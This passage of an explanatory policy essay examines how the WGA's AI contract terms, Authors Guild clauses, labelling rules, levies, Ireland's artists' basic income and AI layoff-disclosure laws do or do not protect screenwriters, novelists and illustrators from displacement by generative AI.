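Suppose the minimum fee is $100,000 for a screenplay and $30,000 for a rewrite. Without Paragraph C, a studio could generate a bad draft, call the writer's job a rewrite and save $70,000. Paragraph C prevents this by keeping the writer's minimum at $100,000.

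The rule covers only AI drafts that nobody has published or exploited before. A studio might try to evade it by publishing a generated story as an ebook and then calling it source material, so the companies also promised not to publish AI writing for that purpose.

Under paragraphs D and E, writers may use AI if the studio consents, and the result still counts as their literary material. The studio may refuse, for example because AI could weaken its copyright. It can't require writers to use a program that generates text, though it may require them to use a plagiarism checker. A writer quoted in LAist's *Writers say AI terms in WGA deal set guardrails for the industry* described the option to use AI as "us being open to the future", even though every writer he knew loathed it.

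Paragraph F leaves the dispute over training open, so the Guild can still argue that studios are not allowed to use scripts to train AI. Paragraph G requires each company to meet with the Guild at least twice a year, if the Guild asks, to discuss the company's use of AI.

Under these terms, a studio may ask a writer to adapt AI material, provided it discloses the material's origin and pays the writer as the first author. Studios must also disclose AI-generated notes on a script, according to the WGA's guide for members, *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*. Some accounts make the terms sound stricter, such as TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks*, which describes them as a ban on requiring writers to adapt AI material.

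The terms give writers a protection that the piece-rate copywriter in the earlier example lacked. If AI halves the time a script takes, the studio can't cut the fee below the minimum, so the writer keeps more of the gain. But the fees of writers who usually earn more than the minimum could still fall towards it.

*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argues that Article 72 protects studios as much as writers and isn't necessarily a union victory. The consultancy has a point about Paragraph D, since studios want scripts whose copyright they can defend. But studios had no copyright reason to pay a full screenplay fee for rewriting a generated draft.

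### Protected fees, fewer jobs

In The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers whose work is fed into AI*, the Guild negotiator John August said in March 2026 that the 2023 protections had "held up" and that studios were not trying to replace writers with AI. But the WGA (2025) counted 1,319 fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, a fall of 42 per cent according to TheWrap's *TV Writing Jobs Fell 42% in the Year After Hollywood Strikes*. In 2025, the number of members of the Guild's western branch with any earnings was still 27 per cent below its peak three years earlier, according to WorldPing's *TV & Film Scribes Aren’t Spinning A Tale This Time*, a summary of a Deadline report.

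AI probably caused little of the initial fall in writing jobs. Jobs fell by about 42 per cent in 2023–24, but about 37 per cent fewer series aired, so jobs per series fell by only about 8 per cent (0.58 ÷ 0.63 = 0.92). If studios had used AI to shrink their writing staffs, jobs per series should have fallen much further. The Guild itself blamed viewers who cancelled cable television, a retreat from streaming series, and the studios' slowness in settling the strike.

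Article 72 could not have prevented these losses, because it sets the terms for writing a script but does not require a studio to order one. The contract's staffing rules do more to protect jobs. They require studios to employ two writers besides the head writer while certain series are in production, and the 2026 agreement extends this requirement to more pay-television and streaming series. The rule applies even if a studio thinks AI could do the work, but only if the studio makes the series.

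### What changed in 2026

The Guild wanted the 2026 agreement to include payment for the use of writers' work to train AI. August argued that writers already receive a share when studios reuse their work, and that licensing scripts to an AI company is another form of reuse. This is a claim about appropriation, since a writer could be owed this payment without having lost a job.

The writers did not get what they sought, and the new text (WGA, 2026) changes only Paragraph G. A studio must now notify the Guild in writing if it sells a licence to train a commercial AI system on members' scripts, and must meet to discuss the licence if asked, including "remuneration, if any". The duty covers only paid licences to outside companies for publicly available systems, so a studio that trained its own private model on the same scripts would not have to give notice. The WGA's *Know Your Rights* (2026)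 describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers", which could make members think payment is more settled than it is.

According to TheWrap, talks on pay for AI training stalled after a $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI collapsed. The studios cited the collapse as evidence that licensing was not yet a serious source of revenue. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel expected the studios to wait until courts decided whether training is fair use.

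The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* found the summary of the deal "fairly light" on AI. This matters more because the contract lasts four years, to 1 May 2030, instead of the usual three (WGA, 2026). In return for the longer contract and other concessions, the Guild obtained at least $321 million in extra contributions for its health fund. That may have been a sensible priority for members who were short of work, but the Guild gave up the chance to renegotiate its AI terms a year earlier, while the technology was improving quickly.

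### Why novelists and illustrators can't copy the deal

Screenwriters also move from job to job. Brookings' *Hollywood writers went on strike to protect their livelihoods from generative AI* compares them to independent contractors, but notes that the Guild bargains for about 11,500 of them with all the major studios at once. Screenwriters have the right to bargain collectively because the studios generally hire them as employees. In exchange, the studios own the copyright in the writers' scripts.

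Novelists and freelance illustrators, by contrast, often keep their copyright, but US law treats most of them as separate businesses. If a thousand illustrators agreed not to draw a book cover for less than $800, they could be prosecuted or sued for fixing prices. The Authors Guild has 17,500 members according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), more than the screenwriters' union, but it can't call a strike against publishers or negotiate minimum advances.

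Instead, it offers model clauses that authors can ask publishers to add to their contracts. One forbids the publisher to use a book for AI training without permission. Others require the author's consent before the publisher uses AI to translate the book, narrate the audiobook or design the cover. Authors must disclose any AI-generated text in their manuscripts. Like Article 72, these clauses limit a company's use of AI without forbidding the writer to use it.

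A model clause is binding only if both sides sign it. A bestselling novelist can insist on one, but a first-time author may fear losing the contract by doing so. The clause on covers is unusual because it lets an author with bargaining power protect an illustrator who has less. The illustrator has no say in the author's contract, but gains a chance of work if the author refuses an AI-generated cover.

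Some countries have relaxed competition law so that freelancers can negotiate together. Ireland amended its law in 2017 to exempt freelance journalists, session musicians and voice-over actors. Since 2021 Australia has let small businesses bargain collectively with their customers. The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow collective bargaining by self-employed people in certain situations, such as when they earn at least half of their income from a single client.

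Such exemptions are based on the assumption that freelancers have little bargaining power because the law stops them from negotiating together. That is partly true, but an exemption doesn't oblige a client to negotiate. Screenwriters can halt a studio's productions by striking, but if illustrators jointly refuse to draw a company's newsletter pictures for less than £200, the company can generate the pictures with AI. Collective bargaining is therefore most likely to help where clients still need people, such as for picture books, and least likely where AI has already replaced most of the work. Critics of such exemptions also warn that a higher minimum fee could lead more clients to try AI.

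### Labels, certificates and upload limits

Labelling assumes that AI works compete with human ones and that buyers would choose differently if they could tell them apart. The EU's AI Act requires labels on realistic fakes, and on AI text about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These rules, which began to apply in August 2026, were designed to prevent deception rather than protect artists, so a generated romance or cartoon usually needs no visible label. In the US, the WGA has endorsed a bill introduced in April 2026 that would support technical standards for identifying and labelling AI content.

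The evidence on whether labels help human creators is mixed. In experiments, people valued art less when they believed AI had made it, but on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI images sold well despite their labels. Labels probably matter more to someone buying a novel or a print than to someone who needs a picture for a slide. They can also hurt people who use AI only for small parts of their work, if buyers don't distinguish that from full automation.

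Certificates instead mark human work. The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark relies on authors' declarations and allows minor uses of AI, such as spell-checking. This spares honest authors the cost of an inspection, but the more readers are willing to pay for certified books, the more a dishonest author gains by lying. It is still unknown whether certified books sell better.

Amazon requires authors who self-publish on its platform to disclose AI-generated content, and it limits how many books they can publish. Under the disclosure rule, in force since September 2023, text that AI wrote counts as AI-generated even if the author edited it substantially. An author who writes the text herself and uses AI to refine it does not have to disclose this. A screenwriter who heavily revises AI text with the studio's consent has produced literary material under the Guild's contract, while a self-published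 novelist who does the same has to report AI-generated text to Amazon.

In the same month, Amazon limited publishers to three new titles a day. Each could still release more than 1,000 books a year, so the limit could stop only the most extreme mass production. Ebook releases were still three times their pre-ChatGPT level in late 2025, and the top-earning pen name in Chakrabarty and colleagues' data reached that position with only eight AI books. A much lower limit would slow high-volume sellers more, but it would also affect companies that publish many human authors through one account.

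### Training, levies and basic income

Training schemes assume that AI is a tool and that workers lose out because they can't use it. The British government aims to give 10 million workers basic AI skills by 2030. Supporters who present such a scheme as a remedy for displacement would need to show that people who learn the tools earn more or find more work. In Denmark, chatbot users' earnings did not measurably rise. Training may still help an individual illustrator compete with others or change occupation. But if every illustrator learns the same tools, clients have no new reason to order more pictures.

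A levy on AI companies assumes that they profit at creators' expense. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed a levy on AI systems that produce literary and artistic works, with the money going to the societies that collect royalties for creators. Europe already has a similar system for private copying, under which buyers of blank discs and recording devices pay a small charge. With a levy, no one would have to prove which books were used to train a model or which commission AI had replaced.

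Who benefits from a levy would depend on how the money is divided. Suppose it raises €100 million a year. Dividing that among a million registered works would resemble a licence fee, paying €100 per work, mostly to people with long careers behind them. If the money went instead to 5,000 working writers and illustrators, each would receive €20,000, which is closer to income support and could include recent graduates. Critics object that AI companies may pass the cost on to customers, including creators who use the tools, and that the levy would treat harmful and harmless uses of AI alike.

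Ireland's basic income for artists is not based on any assumption about whether AI replaces or assists people. In a pilot that began in 2022, the government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and arts workers, chosen at random from about 8,200 eligible applicants. It also followed a control group. Recipients spent more time on their art. An evaluation for the government estimated €1.39 in benefits for each euro of cost, though most of this was a monetary value placed on recipients' improved wellbeing. The government has since replaced the pilot with a longer-term scheme, again for 2,000 people.

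The payment of €16,900 a year would help an illustrator through a long gap between commissions, and she would not have to prove that AI had caused it. But the number of places is fixed, so support would not grow if AI took more work. About three-quarters of eligible applicants to the pilot received nothing. The scheme is also limited to the arts, which excludes most commercial copywriters, even though their work is among the easiest to automate. Supporters can answer that its purpose is to sustain the arts, not to compensate everyone who loses work to AI. The pilot was not designed to test a basic income as compensation for lost work, so its results don't show how well that would work.

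### Would anyone report a commission that was never offered?

Three US states now require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI, according to Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). California's law, signed on 30 September 2026, applies when AI or other automation wholly or substantially causes the displacement. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's labour federation sponsored the bill and that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and potential penalties.

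The law adds information to the notices that employers already had to give 60 days before a mass layoff. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) explains that the law does not change which layoffs count. The requirement generally applies when an employer with at least 75 workers lays off at least 50 of them within 30 days. Few publishers or design studios cut that many jobs at once.

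A federal bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would go further by requiring quarterly reports to the Department of Labor. Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced it in the Senate, and a House version followed in June 2026, but neither has become law. Companies would have to disclose layoffs and hires because of AI, retraining, and "previously occupied positions" left unfilled, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). The bill would therefore track both job gains and job losses, although Hawley argues for it in Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) on the grounds that AI "is already replacing American workers".

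The table applies both sets of rules to an invented magazine company that is large enough to be covered and answers honestly.

| What happens because of AI | California notice | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| The company lays off 60 staff at once, including five illustrators | Counted | Counted |
| It lays off one staff illustrator | Not counted | Counted |
| A copywriter resigns and the company leaves her job unfilled | Not counted | Counted |
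| It stops ordering pictures from a freelancer | Not counted | Not counted |
| A manager generates a picture instead of offering a commission | Not counted | Not counted |

The federal bill would be much better than California's law at recording the slow loss of salaried jobs, but neither would count commissions that are never offered, which is how most illustrators lose work. A freelancer does not occupy a position, so a company has no vacancy to report when it stops hiring her.

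Another problem is that employers may not report their reasons for layoffs honestly. New York began asking about automation on its layoff notices in March 2025, and by early 2026 no employer had named it as a cause. Employers have been more willing to mention AI elsewhere. Giella cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted 142,393 US job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. A company may blame AI in public because it sounds more modern than weak sales, but avoid naming it on a legal form. The notices could therefore understate AI's role in layoffs, and Challenger's count could overstate it.

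Warner and other senators have also asked for questions about AI in existing federal surveys (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). One of these, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, collects data from employers about jobs on their payrolls, so it misses the self-employed, as the reporting bill does. Another, the Current Population Survey, is based on household interviews and includes the self-employed. Its interviewers could ask illustrators whether their paid work had fallen, though illustrators would often not know whether AI was the reason.
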